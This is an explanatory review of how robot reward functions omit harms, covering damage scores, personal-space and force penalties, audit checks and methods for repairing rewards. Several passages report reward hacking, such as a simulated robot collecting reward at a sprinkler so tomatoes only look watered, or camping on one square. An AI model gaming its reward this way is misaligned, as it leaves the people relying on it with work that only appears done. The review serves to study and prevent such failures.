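In one set of experiments, policies learned five tasks purely by imitating people. The policy for wiping a counter finished the task in every run but did so safely in only 35%. The robot damaged itself by pressing its arm too hard against the counter. Policies did better when the researchers removed every demonstration in which something had lost more than five points of health. They also did better when the demonstrators could see live health bars on their screens.

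The researchers also tested GR00T, an NVIDIA model that controls a robot using camera images and written instructions. They used it without further training and counted a run as safe only if it caused no damage.

| Task | Completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Igniting wood | 60% | 0% |
| Opening a cupboard-style single door | 92% | 32% |
| Turning on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
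| Turning on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Moving food from the counter to the microwave | 20% | 20% |

Every completed run in the last row was safe, but the average health across all runs of that task was only about 29. The safe fifth of the runs had a health of 100, so the failed runs must have averaged about 12. The safe completion rate counts a failed run that broke nothing the same as one that heavily damaged the kitchen, so a designer also needs to look at damage in the failed runs.

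Finally, the researchers ran two imitation policies for shelving and two for pouring on a real Franka Panda robot arm. In each pair, one policy had learned from demonstrations without live health bars, and the other from a set of demonstrations that excluded those that caused damage. Real objects have no health score, so the researchers recorded whether the robot toppled something fragile or spilled water on a laptop.

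| Real arm, 20 runs each | Completed | Completed safely | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations without health bars | 70% | 5% | 75% |
| Damaging demonstrations removed | 75% | 65% | 15% |

The drop from 15 unsafe runs to 3 is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few runs. It suggests that the simulated damage resembles real damage closely enough to be useful. The comparison doesn't test the damage reward on hardware, because neither policy was trained with one.

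### Limits of the damage score

The health score is a rough model that doesn't simulate cracks or burns, and Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that the real damage may differ from the computed amount. Heat and liquid damage are available only in OmniGibson, which gives each object one temperature and so can't represent a pan with a hot base and a cool handle. The formulas also subtract damage at every physics step regardless of the step's length, so the same steady squeeze would do twice as much damage in a simulation with steps half as long.

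Someone also has to set the values by hand for each object. In the published table, a beer bottle and a wineglass both have a limit of 15, while a wine bottle has a limit of 50. Balaji and colleagues suggest starting from a similar object and adjusting the values until they work well, which brings back the trial and error described earlier. These choices also affect safe completion rates, because a wineglass with a limit of 30 would survive some runs that now count as unsafe.

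In *OOPSIERECOVER*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) infer both the cost and its threshold from five to eight human corrections per task.

Damage scores can also leave things out, since an object without a score can't lose health. The 32 tasks list possible damage to crockery, food, furniture, electronics and the robot, but not to people, who have no damage score.

### How close a robot comes to people

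Most of the direct evidence on rewards and people comes from simulated crowds. In *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026) trained a robot to reach a goal among 15 simulated pedestrians. The baseline reward adds 10 for reaching the goal, subtracts 10 for a collision, and includes a guidance term that rewards progress. It therefore discourages the robot from hitting people, but passing someone at 5 cm scores the same as passing at a metre.

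They then added a term for personal space. Each pedestrian is surrounded by a field of discomfort that is strongest close to the body and fades over a few metres, roughly following the distances that the anthropologist Edward Hall described for intimate, personal, social and public contact. The software averages this field over the area around the robot to get a cost C. At each step the reward changes by

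−15 × (C now − C one step ago),

so the robot loses reward as it approaches people and gains reward as it moves away.

The table shows the results in a corridor for two existing navigation methods. All other parts of the reward and the training stayed the same.

| Corridor, simulated | AttnGraph, baseline | AttnGraph, with personal space | MultiSoc, baseline | MultiSoc, with personal space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
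| Closest distance to a person | 0.16 m | 0.67 m | 0.19 m | 0.71 m |
| Runs that reached the goal | 72% | 74% | 60% | 80% |
| Runs with a collision | 27% | 23% | 38% | 20% |
| Travel time | 13.4 s | 14.4 s | 12.4 s | 14.5 s |

The robot kept much further from people and reached the goal at least as often, though its trips were slightly longer. In a second scenario, where people cross a circle, the distance increased less, from 0.48 m to 0.65 m with one method and to 0.58 m with the other. These distances cover only successful runs, so they leave out the collisions. With both methods, the robot still hit somebody in at least a fifth of the corridor runs. The reward already penalised collisions, so the robot hit people because it failed to learn from that penalty, not because the reward lacked a term.

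The personal-space penalty closely resembles the potential-based guidance described earlier, because the robot regains most of what it loses approaching a person once it has moved past them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that C rises by 0.1 during the approach and falls by the same amount 20 steps later. The robot loses 1.5 and then regains 1.5, which is worth 1.23 after discounting at 0.99 per step. The close pass lowers the return by only about 0.27, compared with 10 for reaching the goal. Even a small loss can matter when the baseline reward gives distance no value. But some of the improvement probably comes from easier learning, since the penalty gives the robot feedback long before a collision, as Soualhi and colleagues also suggest.

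They compared this term with a human-centred one that penalises approaching people at high speed. In the corridor, the speed term raised the success rate of one learning method, MultiSoc, from 60% to 77%, but lowered that of another, AttnGraph, from 72% to 59%, with more collisions.

### Too much caution, and people who differ

A strong penalty for closeness, like a strong crash penalty, can make a robot too cautious. When Soualhi and colleagues raised the weight on personal space too far, the robot avoided narrow gaps it could have used and reached its goal less often. *EmoBipedNav* (2025) reports a similar effect in a simulated two-legged robot. When the penalty for entering someone's discomfort zone was raised from the usual 0.1 to 0.6, the robot entered fewer zones but took longer to arrive.

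A proximity penalty can have a narrow usable range. *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (2024) varied the distance at which a robot starts to lose reward for being near a pedestrian. At zero, the robot often hit people. Above 0.1 m, it often ran out of time before reaching the goal. Since 0.1 m is very close to a stranger, a designer who tuned this distance for success rate alone might well choose a value that people dislike.

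People also want different amounts of space. In *Socially Integrated Navigation* (2024), simulated people had personal spaces of different sizes that the robot couldn't see. A robot with fixed social behaviour drove straight on and pushed one person back as they tried to keep their distance. A robot that adapted to people's reactions caused fewer violations of personal space. *SocNavGym* (2023) argues more broadly that a hand-written discomfort penalty ignores the social situation, and proposes replacing it with a measure learned from people's ratings.

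Designers have tried to account for some of the social situation around a robot in the reward function. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) lists penalties for moving against the flow of pedestrians and for cutting through a space where people are interacting. It also warns that prioritising such terms may limit the robot to one style of navigation.

None of these simulations includes a real person who could feel crowded. The researchers measure comfort by a distance or a count that they chose, which is often close to what the new reward term measures, so some improvement is almost guaranteed. Soualhi and colleagues plan to study human preferences and run tests on a real robot.

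Even a robot whose reward correctly penalises touching people can also run into their feet if its sensors don't detect them. Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, point out that many mobile robots carry a laser scanner 10 to 20 cm above the floor, which detects shins but misses shoes, which stick out 20 to 30 cm in front of the ankle. Vaglio and colleagues therefore built a simulator in which the laser detects only the legs but touching any part of the shoe counts as a collision. Their reward also teaches the robot to stop and wait when a person is very close. They ran the resulting policy on a real TurtleBot 4 among people indoors.

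### How hard a robot presses

A force term in the reward made the simulated handovers described earlier much gentler. Dressing a person is harder because the robot pulls on them through the cloth.

In *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied a robot that pulls a sleeve up a person's arm. Its policy had learned in simulation from a reward for progress along the arm, with extra terms to keep the gripper from coming too close. They moved the policy to a second simulation with different physical properties and compared several ways to limit the force.

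| Simulated dressing | Share of arm dressed | Average force above the limit (simulator units) |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no force information | 0.77 | 45.5 |
| Policy with force sensing and a force penalty in its reward | 0.58 | 7.5 |
| Original policy plus a learned correction with the same sensing and penalty | 0.77 | 24.6 |
| Policy trained with a constraint on force | 0.52 | 4.8 |
| Original policy with a filter on its actions | 0.74 | 2.7 |

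The force penalty reduced excess force, but the policy that reduced it most also dressed less of the arm. The policies trained with the penalty also had a force sensor and further training, so the penalty alone may not account for the whole change. The filter did best overall. It uses a separate model to predict the force each possible action would cause, discards actions whose predicted force exceeds the limit, and picks the remaining action that the original policy ranks highest. It needed 225 practice runs in the second simulation, compared with about 8,000 for each of the three methods that retrained or corrected the policy there.

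Sun and colleagues then tested the filter on ten people in 240 dressing trials, with a limit of 5.4 newtons. Averaged over each trial, the force above the limit was 0.09 newtons with the filter and 0.34 to 0.39 newtons for two versions without it. The sleeve also covered more of the arm with the filter, 81% instead of 71%, because a high force often means the sleeve has caught on something. Participants also gave the filtered version better ratings for force and comfort.

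This is good physical evidence that a policy trained in simulation can pull too hard, but weaker evidence that its reward was at fault. Sun and colleagues blame the simulator, where clothes rarely snag because they are stretchier and more slippery than real ones. It also isn't clear that the reward left force out. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, base their training on the same earlier reward and describe it as also discouraging excessive force, though a force term is of little use if the simulated forces are wrong.

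Hao and colleagues therefore did part of the training with real people. They recorded 192 dressing trials with eight participants, scored them with a reward for progress and a penalty for excessive force, and used them to retrain the policy, which now also received force readings. In 264 new trials with 12 other people, who moved their arms while the robot dressed them, participants typically agreed that the force was appropriate and the process comfortable. Their ratings of the two comparison systems, one of which was the filter, were closer to neutral. Because the retraining, the force readings and the penalty were introduced together, the study can't separate their effects. The participants in both dressing studies were 39 or younger, while the people most likely to need such help are older and frailer.

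Humanoid robots can also press too hard because their reward functions often score them on how exactly they copy a recorded human movement, so the policy treats a person's push as a disturbance to resist. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured this resistance in *GentleHumanoid* by pulling the wrist of a real Unitree G1 with a force gauge while the robot held a pose.

| Policy on the real robot | Force at the wrist |
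|---|---|
| Trained to copy movements | Peak of 24.6 N |
| Trained to copy movements while resisting pushes of up to 30 N | Peak of 51.1 N |
| GentleHumanoid, with its limit set to 10 N | About 5 to 15 N |

Training the robot to withstand pushes, which engineers usually consider a safety feature, doubled the force a person needed to move its arm. In another test, both comparison policies made the robot squeeze a balloon until it lost its balance and dropped the balloon.

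GentleHumanoid still rewards the robot for copying the movement, but also for behaving as if soft springs were holding its arms in place. It subtracts 6 from the reward when the contact force goes more than 10 newtons over the chosen limit. When the robot hugged a mannequin fitted with pressure sensors, the forces stayed bounded even if the mannequin stood slightly out of place, whereas the comparison policies pressed harder or couldn't complete the hug. But Lu and colleagues also changed the forces on the robot during training, so the gentler behaviour isn't due to the reward alone. On the real robot, the force still sometimes went 1 to 3 newtons over the limit.

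### Accidents outside the laboratory

None of these studies traces an injury to a missing reward term. They measure distances, forces and ratings in experiments where somebody was ready to stop the robot. Both dressing studies, for example, ended a trial if the force exceeded a safety threshold, which was 15 newtons in one and 18 in the other.

Published accounts of accidents with household robots contain little about rewards. Besides the vacuum cleaner that caught a sleeping woman's hair, Saisubramanian and colleagues describe one in Florida that ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house as it carried on cleaning. They attribute such cases to a machine's limited knowledge of its surroundings. The first vacuum cleaner reportedly mistook the hair for dust, so a penalty for touching hair wouldn't have helped.

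## Checking a reward for omissions before and after training

Accounts of accidents rarely mention a robot's reward, so a designer has to look for missing terms directly. The designer can do part of this search using only the formula, but the rest requires recordings of a trained robot.

### Listing outcomes before training

The first step is to list the outcomes that matter, and the people they matter to, without looking at the formula. A designer who starts from the existing terms will probably list only what those terms measure. Knox and colleagues point out that the people affected, and the weight their interests deserve, depend on where a machine works. The designer therefore has to review the list for each new setting.

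In an invented example, a household robot carries a dirty plate from the dining table to the kitchen counter. Its reward adds 10 when the plate reaches the counter, subtracts 0.1 for every second, and subtracts 2 each time the robot's base knocks into furniture. A run ends if the plate falls on the floor, and there is no discounting. The second step is to mark which part of the formula measures each outcome.

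| Outcome | Who it matters to | What measures it |
|---|---|---|
| The plate reaches the counter | Household | Goal term |
| The job doesn't take long | Household | Time penalty |
| The plate stays whole | Household | Termination, but only for falls to the floor |
| The chairs stay undamaged | Household | Contact penalty, but a brush costs as much as a hard blow |
| Papers on the counter stay dry | Whoever left them there | Nothing |
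| The robot keeps clear of people | Household and guests | Nothing |
| The flat below stays quiet at night | Neighbours | Nothing |

A reward term that measures only part of what its name suggests is easier to overlook than a missing term, because someone reading quickly sees the right name. Not every gap needs a new term, since a separate controller may cover some of them.

It also helps to put the return into words. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox suggests designing rewards whose return has a plain meaning. If a robot loses 1 per step until it reaches its goal, the return is minus the time it took. If it earns 1 for each step towards the goal, the return is only a count of those steps, which can lead to the circling described earlier. For the plate robot, one knock against a chair lowers the return as much as taking 20 seconds longer. People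 in the household can judge whether that sounds right, even if none of them can read the formula.

These checks can't find an outcome that nobody thinks of. A list of hazards from a safety standard helps, but it won't include something as specific as the papers on the counter.

### The eight checks

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for driving rewards, most of which carry over to other tasks. Failing any of the first four shows a fault in the reward, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

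1. Look for guidance mixed with goals, meaning terms that pay for how the robot does the task and not for the result. Each needs a proof or a good argument that it leaves the best policy alone.
2. Pick two runs that everyone would rank the same way, and check that the formula ranks them that way too.
3. Work out how much risk the reward tolerates, using the break-even test, and compare that with the risk people accept.
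4. If a trained policy keeps doing something unwanted, check whether the reward encourages it.
5. Look for outcomes that matter but that no term measures.
6. Look for outcomes that two terms both measure. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair bills, for example, both charge for damage to the car itself.
7. Ask whether the reward came out of trial and error and, if so, why the designer made each edit.
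8. Write down the whole problem: the reward, the discount, the terminations and the length of a time step. Gaps in that description may mean that nobody thought about them.

Only the fourth check needs a trained policy. Knox calls the second check "the most powerful method I'm aware of", and it takes little more than arithmetic.

The older driving papers Knox and colleagues surveyed did badly on the first check. The researchers judged that 13 of the 19 mixed guidance with goals, and that another two arguably did. The guidance terms rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, for overtaking, or for steering straight at all times. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Of the eight papers with such guidance that the researchers examined closely, none separated the guidance from the true reward, and only one discussed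 the guidance's bad effects.

Even a small amount of guidance in a reward can cause serious harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a small example, that slightly confusing means with ends in a reward learned from people's choices can lead to severely misaligned behaviour. Knox advises keeping guidance separate from the true reward and plotting the return with guidance alongside the true return during training. If the return with guidance keeps rising while the true return falls, the guidance is teaching the robot the wrong behaviour.

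On the eighth check, only 1 of the 10 papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely gave its reward, discount, terminations and time step in full. Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details by writing to the papers' authors. As earlier examples showed, changing the discount or the termination conditions can change which policy is best.

The sixth check needs some judgement because overlapping terms can be useful, as the smoothness terms in walking rewards are. But a designer who sees two modest weights may not notice that together they make a large one.

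### Editing one act out of a recorded run

The earlier test compared the reward's scores for the intended run and the actual one. Once a policy exists, a designer can apply the same test to a single act. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a run that contains an unwanted act, changing it as little as possible to remove the act, and scoring both versions with the written reward. If the version with the unwanted act scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. If the scores are equal, the reward omits the act. If the version with the act scores lower, the problem again seems to lie in the learning.

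In this example, whose numbers are invented, the plate robot takes 40 seconds to complete a run and does three things its owners dislike. It clips a chair on the way, puts the wet plate on a letter although there is bare counter beside it, and lets go of the plate a few centimetres too high, which saves two seconds. The designer edits the run to remove one of these acts at a time.

| Version of the run | Delivery | Time | Knocks | Return |
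|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | +10 | −4.0 | −2 | 4.0 |
| Robot lowers the plate gently | +10 | −4.2 | −2 | 3.8 |
| Robot puts the plate beside the letter | +10 | −4.0 | −2 | 4.0 |
| Robot doesn't clip the chair | +10 | −4.0 | 0 | 6.0 |

The reward encourages dropping the plate, because the recorded run scores 0.2 more than the gentle one. What happens to the letter does not affect the score. Clipping the chair already lowers the score by 2 points, so the problem there is probably in the learning rather than the reward.

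The separate columns show that dropping the plate scores higher only because it saves time. No term measures how hard the plate lands, so this is also an omission. A penalty for hard landings would have to exceed 0.2 to make dropping the plate score lower, while any penalty would break the tie over the letter.

The verdict on the chair could still be wrong, because the edit removed the collision but kept the robot's decision to squeeze past. Suppose the robot clips the chair on only one run in ten when it squeezes past, and a wider route takes five seconds longer. Squeezing past then returns 6.0 − 0.1 × 2 = 5.8 on average, and the wider route returns 5.5. The robot has therefore learned the behaviour that the reward favours, and the penalty for a knock would have to exceed 5 for the wider route to score higher. When an outcome depends on chance, the designer should change the choice that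 led to it and compare average returns over many runs.

In a simulator, a designer can restore a state saved just before the act, steer the robot through the alternative, and replay the rest as closely as possible. With a real robot, the designer can recalculate by hand the few reward terms that would have changed. For either method, someone must first notice the act and recognise it as unwanted. Someone watching a video could easily miss a wet letter, and a simulated kitchen probably wouldn't include letters.

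### Searching for surroundings that mislead the robot

An edited run tests the reward only in the room where the robot made the recording. The simplest remedy is to move the furniture, add people, change the floor and watch the robot again. If it misbehaves in the rearranged room, the edited-run test helps show whether the reward or the learning caused the problem.

Random changes waste a lot of effort, though, because in most rooms the designer would see nothing wrong. Suppose the household wants a penalty of 20 for knocking a chair, and the designer has written 2. In a room with wide gaps, the robot avoids the chairs under either penalty. It also does so if the only clear route takes ten seconds longer, which loses 1 point. If the clear route takes a minute longer and loses 6 points, the robot goes round under a penalty of 20 but pushes through the chair under a penalty of 2, so the designer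 can see the mistake only in this third room.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, automated the search for such rooms. They tested it on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane among other vehicles and traffic cones. The car's reward is a weighted sum of six features, such as speed and closeness to other cars. The method builds on inverse reward design, and works as follows:

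1. The designer writes weights that produce good driving in one or more environments.
2. The software keeps a large set of other weights that the designer might really have meant. A set of weights counts as plausible if the car's behaviour under the written reward would also score well under it in those environments.
3. It samples new environments at random and plans the best drive under each plausible set of weights in each one.
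4. It shows the designer the environment that should narrow down the plausible weights most, which tends to be one where they lead to different driving.
5. The designer revises the reward for that environment, and the loop repeats.

He and Dragan first tested this method with simulated designers whose true reward they knew. It found good weights faster than picking environments at random or picking the most crowded ones. They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds, and counted seven kinds of violation in the results, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping. Rewards designed with the method caused the fewest violations in environments the experts hadn't seen.

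An engineer would often not have picked the environments it proposed. In one, the car crashed on a fairly empty road with only two other vehicles. In others, the car narrowly missed something, which the experts rated as bad driving although it broke none of the seven rules. According to He and Dragan, companies commonly search for environments with many rule violations, and such a search would have missed these cases.

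However, the method has no way to search for missing features. All the plausible rewards use the same six features and differ only in the weights. If no feature measures splashing pedestrians, puddles can't produce any difference between the candidate rewards, so the software has no basis for proposing a wet road. The designer has to see a splash by chance, or imagine one, and then add a feature for it. The method can then use all the earlier designs to recalculate which rewards are plausible.

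The method also needs a realistic set of environments. It takes a lot of computing because it solves a planning problem for every combination of weights and environment. He and Dragan left open how to combine it efficiently with reinforcement learning, where each planning problem could become a training run.

### Comparing the reward's ranking with people's

The second check compares one pair of runs. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends it to many pairs. It is the score mentioned earlier that helped practitioners choose between two rewards. A person ranks some runs, the formula ranks the same runs by their returns, and the coefficient measures how well the rankings agree:

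σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

The plate robot shows how an omission lowers the coefficient. Its owners prefer each of the three edited runs to the recorded one. The reward also scores the chair run higher than the recorded one, but it scores the gentle-landing run lower and the letter run the same. P, Q and X₀ are therefore all 1 and Y₀ is 0, which gives a coefficient of 0.

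Muslimani and colleagues prove that harmless, potential-based guidance doesn't change the coefficient for runs that never end, as long as the runs in each pair start alike. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change it either.

A high agreement score can hide a serious fault because every pair of outcomes counts equally. In the driving example, a safe trip returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of the safe trip and a 10% chance of the crash averages 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, which gives a coefficient of 0.67. The one disagreement is about whether to accept a one-in-ten chance of crashing, so a designer should check the list of mismatched pairs as well as the score.

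The choice of runs matters more than their number. In a small grid task, scores from 12 runs correlated highly with scores from 1,200, but Muslimani and colleagues had deliberately varied the runs by partly training agents on different rewards. If the letter stays dry in every run, ranking the runs cannot show that the reward ignores whether it gets wet.

In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the coefficient helps people write a reward as well as choose one. Eleven practitioners adjusted eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander after watching 15 pairs of clips in which an expert had marked the better run. All could see each run's return, and six could also see the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards touched down on the pad in 63% of test runs, compared with 20% for the other five.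 With so few people, these averages are very uncertain. The work was still slow, taking an average of 44 adjustments per person with the coefficient and 50 without it.

Participants received a fixed list of features, which the study assumed was sufficient. The results are therefore evidence that the coefficient helps people set weights. A low score that no choice of weights can raise would strongly suggest that a term is missing, but participants were not asked to find missing terms.

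### Reporting success and safe completion separately

An automatic check can rank runs without human labels by treating every successful run as better than every failed one. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) uses this rule to test reward code without retraining the robot. However, the check would pass a reward that led the robot to break the plate's rim on every delivery.

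The same problem affects test results, as the gap between completed and safely completed tasks in OopsieVerse showed. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, reports that many simulated benchmarks decide success by a true-or-false check on the final state. Such a check can show that the plate is on the counter, but not how it got there.

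Reporting only safe completion would lose information too, as two invented policies with 100 runs each show.

| Result of the run | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Finished, no damage | 60 | 72 |
| Finished, with damage | 30 | 3 |
| Not finished, no damage | 5 | 24 |
| Not finished, with damage | 5 | 1 |

Policy A has a higher success rate than policy B (90% against 75%), but policy B has a higher safe completion rate (72% against 60%). Policy A damages something in 35 runs, so the designer should look for a missing or weak penalty. Policy B rarely damages anything and mostly needs to get better at the task. A single percentage for either policy wouldn't show which problem it has.

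A report of no failures should also state the number of runs. If a robot finishes 50 runs without damage, its true damage rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

Measuring near misses requires something finer than a count of accidents. Wan and colleagues describe checkers that return a margin, which is positive when a run obeys a rule and negative when the run breaks it. If the rule is that the gripper must close within 25 cm of the table, closing at 5 cm scores higher than closing at 20 cm, and closing at 30 cm scores below zero. A margin based on distance from a person would distinguish a robot that passes at arm's length from one that misses by a finger's width.

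### Human judgement and scale

Abouelazm and colleagues argue in their 2024 review of driving rewards that the eight checks are hard to carry out. For example, they consider it impractical to check by hand for behaviour that a reward unintentionally encourages in a domain as complex as driving. They found no automatic framework for validating rewards and called for one, with automatically generating critical traffic scenarios as a first step.

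Checking a reward is worthwhile even though nobody can work through every situation a car might meet. Comparing two imagined drives takes a few minutes, however complicated the traffic is, and it was enough to catch the rewards that ranked a crash above staying parked. The impossibility of covering every situation is a much stronger objection to treating a pass as proof of safety than to doing the check.

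Researchers have since at least partly automated several of these steps. To list outcomes, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have one language model play the people affected and another act as facilitator. The two discuss what people might want, decide which objectives the available observations can measure, and turn those into code. The method then compares imagined runs that are described only by their totals on each measure and differ in at most two of those totals. This makes the trade-offs easy to judge without running a robot. However, the method discards objectives that the observations can't measure. These may be the most useful ones for finding omissions, so a designer should save them.

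Software can also produce the pairs for an edited-run test. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, start from a moment in a recorded run and search for a short alternative that is similar and realistic but earns a clearly different reward. They designed this method for learned rewards, but it should also work on a hand-written formula. In a grid version of a burning building, a neural network standing in for a human learned to predict the reward better from such pairs, though not perfectly. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) generates alternative runs for machines, such as robots, whose commands vary smoothly. With both methods, a person still has to judge which run in each pair is better.

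Searching for critical scenarios is probably the most developed method. *Dynasto* (2026) trains a second vehicle to cause collisions with the car under test on a two-lane highway, then searches over starting conditions. It favours plausible failures, allowing the tested car a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) adds the failures it finds to its library of scenarios. In *AED* (2025), a language model writes the rewards that train agents to cause accidents, but human evaluators watch videos and pick the best and worst of those rewards. All three look for accidents, which somebody has already defined as bad, so they are better at exposing a weak penalty than a missing one.

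Judging the runs is the hardest part to hand over to a model. *RoboReward* (2026) tested models that score robot videos, including Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a 2025 Google model for robotics. In one video the robot failed to grip a drawer handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave it 5 out of 5. In another the robot opened the drawer and got 2. Newer models may well do better, but both mistakes were about whether the task had succeeded, which is easier to see than a scratch or a frightened bystander.

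Wan and colleagues find throughout their survey that the easier a verdict is to obtain and the more often it is given, the less one can learn about the task from a high score. They recommend testing the checker, for instance by comparing its verdicts with human labels or by searching for inputs that it scores wrongly. To catch omissions, the labelled set should include runs in which the robot finished the task but broke something on the way, since a success detector is most likely to pass those runs.

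## Repairing the reward with human feedback and with AI models

A designer who finds that the reward is missing a term can add it by hand, but then has to choose a measurement and a weight and tune the reward again. The designer can instead keep the baseline reward and have software learn what it lacks. The software can learn this from the circumstances in which the designer wrote the formula, from people's judgements of the trained robot, or from an AI model that watches the robot.

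### The written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, the method behind the earlier lava example, needs no new feedback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take the probability that a designer would write the reward r̂ to be proportional to

exp(β × J),

where J is the return, under the designer's true reward, of a robot that optimises r̂ in the surroundings the designer had in mind. The number β sets how skilled the designer is. The software then works backwards with Bayes' rule, from the reward it received to the true rewards that could have led someone to write it.

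The training area had no lava, so the software keeps a wide range of possible reward values for lava. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step subtracts 1 from the reward and that a step on lava might also add 0, −10 or +5. One route to the goal takes 6 steps, 2 of them on lava, and another, which avoids the lava, takes 10 steps.

| Extra reward for a step on lava | Through the lava | Around it |
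|---|---|---|
| 0, as written | −6 | −10 |
| −10 | −26 | −10 |
| +5 | +4 | −10 |

A robot that takes the formula literally goes through the lava. So does a robot that averages the three possibilities, because the lava route then scores −9.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst plausible value. The lava route then scores −26, so the robot goes around the lava.

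They tested this in a simulated grid where lava covered 5% of the test maps and none of the training map. The cautious robot entered the lava much less often than the literal one. In a harder version, the software received 50 numbers describing each square, with no label for lava. The designer's reward came from a linear fit to examples of grass, dirt and goal squares. The cautious robot still avoided the lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or goal. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the goal, which misled the literal robot. The sorting also made it harder for the cautious robot to infer the range of plausible rewards.

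The caution applies to anything unfamiliar, whether or not it is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. In a house, where the robot keeps coming across new rugs and toys, this caution could stop it from doing much. The researchers expect the robot will need to ask the designer about unfamiliar things instead of always avoiding them.

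Inverse reward design has a more serious problem when the reward function omits something that was present during training. If the training room contained a vase and the trained robot broke it, the method treats that behaviour as roughly what the designer wanted, and therefore as evidence that the designer doesn't mind broken vases. The method may then reinforce the designer's oversight, even though it can protect things that were absent from training.

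### Learning a correction from comparisons

When the robot misbehaves even in its training surroundings, somebody has to supply new information. One approach leaves the baseline alone and adds a learned correction g:

r(s, a, s′) = baseline(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

Any true reward can be written this way, since g is whatever the baseline gets wrong. The approach saves work only if g is simpler than the whole reward. For the robot with the box, the baseline already covers delivery and time, so g has to cover only the vase.

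People supply the information by watching two runs and picking the better one. To turn their choices into numbers, these methods usually assume that the chance of preferring run A to run B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(return of A − return of B))).

When two runs have equal returns, each has a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A run that leads by 2 points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts g until the predicted choices match the real ones.

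Preference-Based Reward Repair, the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, also uses a reference policy, which might imitate a few human demonstrations or follow simple rules. It needn't be good. The method repeats five steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward, which at first is just the baseline.
2. Record some runs of that policy and an equal number of runs of the reference policy.
3. Pair each run of one policy with each run of the other, and ask which is better.
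4. Fit g to all the answers collected so far.
5. Add g to the baseline and start again.

In the earlier vase example, the path through the vase scored −10 and the path around it −12. Under the baseline, the formula above gives a 12% chance that a person would prefer the careful run. Suppose the reference policy goes around the vase and the person prefers its run. The software could fit that answer by raising the reward for the careful run or lowering it for the destructive one. If g subtracts 5 at the moment the vase breaks, the predicted chance rises to 95%.

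Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues steer the software towards lowering. In words, fitting g minimises

mismatch with the answers + λ₁ × (size of g on pairs the baseline ranks correctly) + λ₂ × (size of g on the preferred run in pairs it ranks wrongly).

The second part leaves the baseline unchanged where it already matches people's rankings. The third discourages changes to the reward for the run that the person liked, so most of the correction applies to the run they disliked. This suits a baseline that gives too much reward, as one with a missing penalty does. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as the baseline's correct rankings accumulate, so the software can still raise rewards if people's answers require it.

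One of their tests shows why it matters whether g raises or lowers the reward. A robot in a small grid has to water tomatoes by visiting them, but the baseline also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler that only makes the tomatoes look watered. The reference policy waters only three of the tomatoes. With an ordinary fit, g raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, so the robot copied it and never tried the other tomatoes. Lowering the reward for the sprinkler instead left the robot free to find the other tomatoes.

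### Results on four simulated problems

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four of the problems that Pan and colleagues had used to study faulty rewards.

| Test bed | Fault in the baseline | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown rules in a pandemic | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | 6,241 |
| Insulin for a patient with diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment ahead of health | 1,521 |
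| Self-driving cars joining a motorway | Rewards average speed, so the cars block the slip road | 361 |
| Tomato grid | Pays when the tomatoes only look watered | 361 |

None of these is a robot with legs or an arm. The cars come closest, but the simulation is about traffic flow.

After two rounds, the repaired reward produced better policies than every alternative on three of the problems and matched the best alternative on traffic. Its policies eventually beat the reference policy on all four. The alternatives included learning a reward from comparisons alone, with no baseline. In repeated trials, none of them did significantly better than the repaired reward once feedback had begun.

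Learning from scratch also produced a new loophole. After about 1,800 comparisons in the tomato grid, the software had learned that people preferred runs with more visits to tomatoes. It rewarded every step spent on a tomato square, while the true reward gave credit only for the first visit, so the robot stayed on one square.

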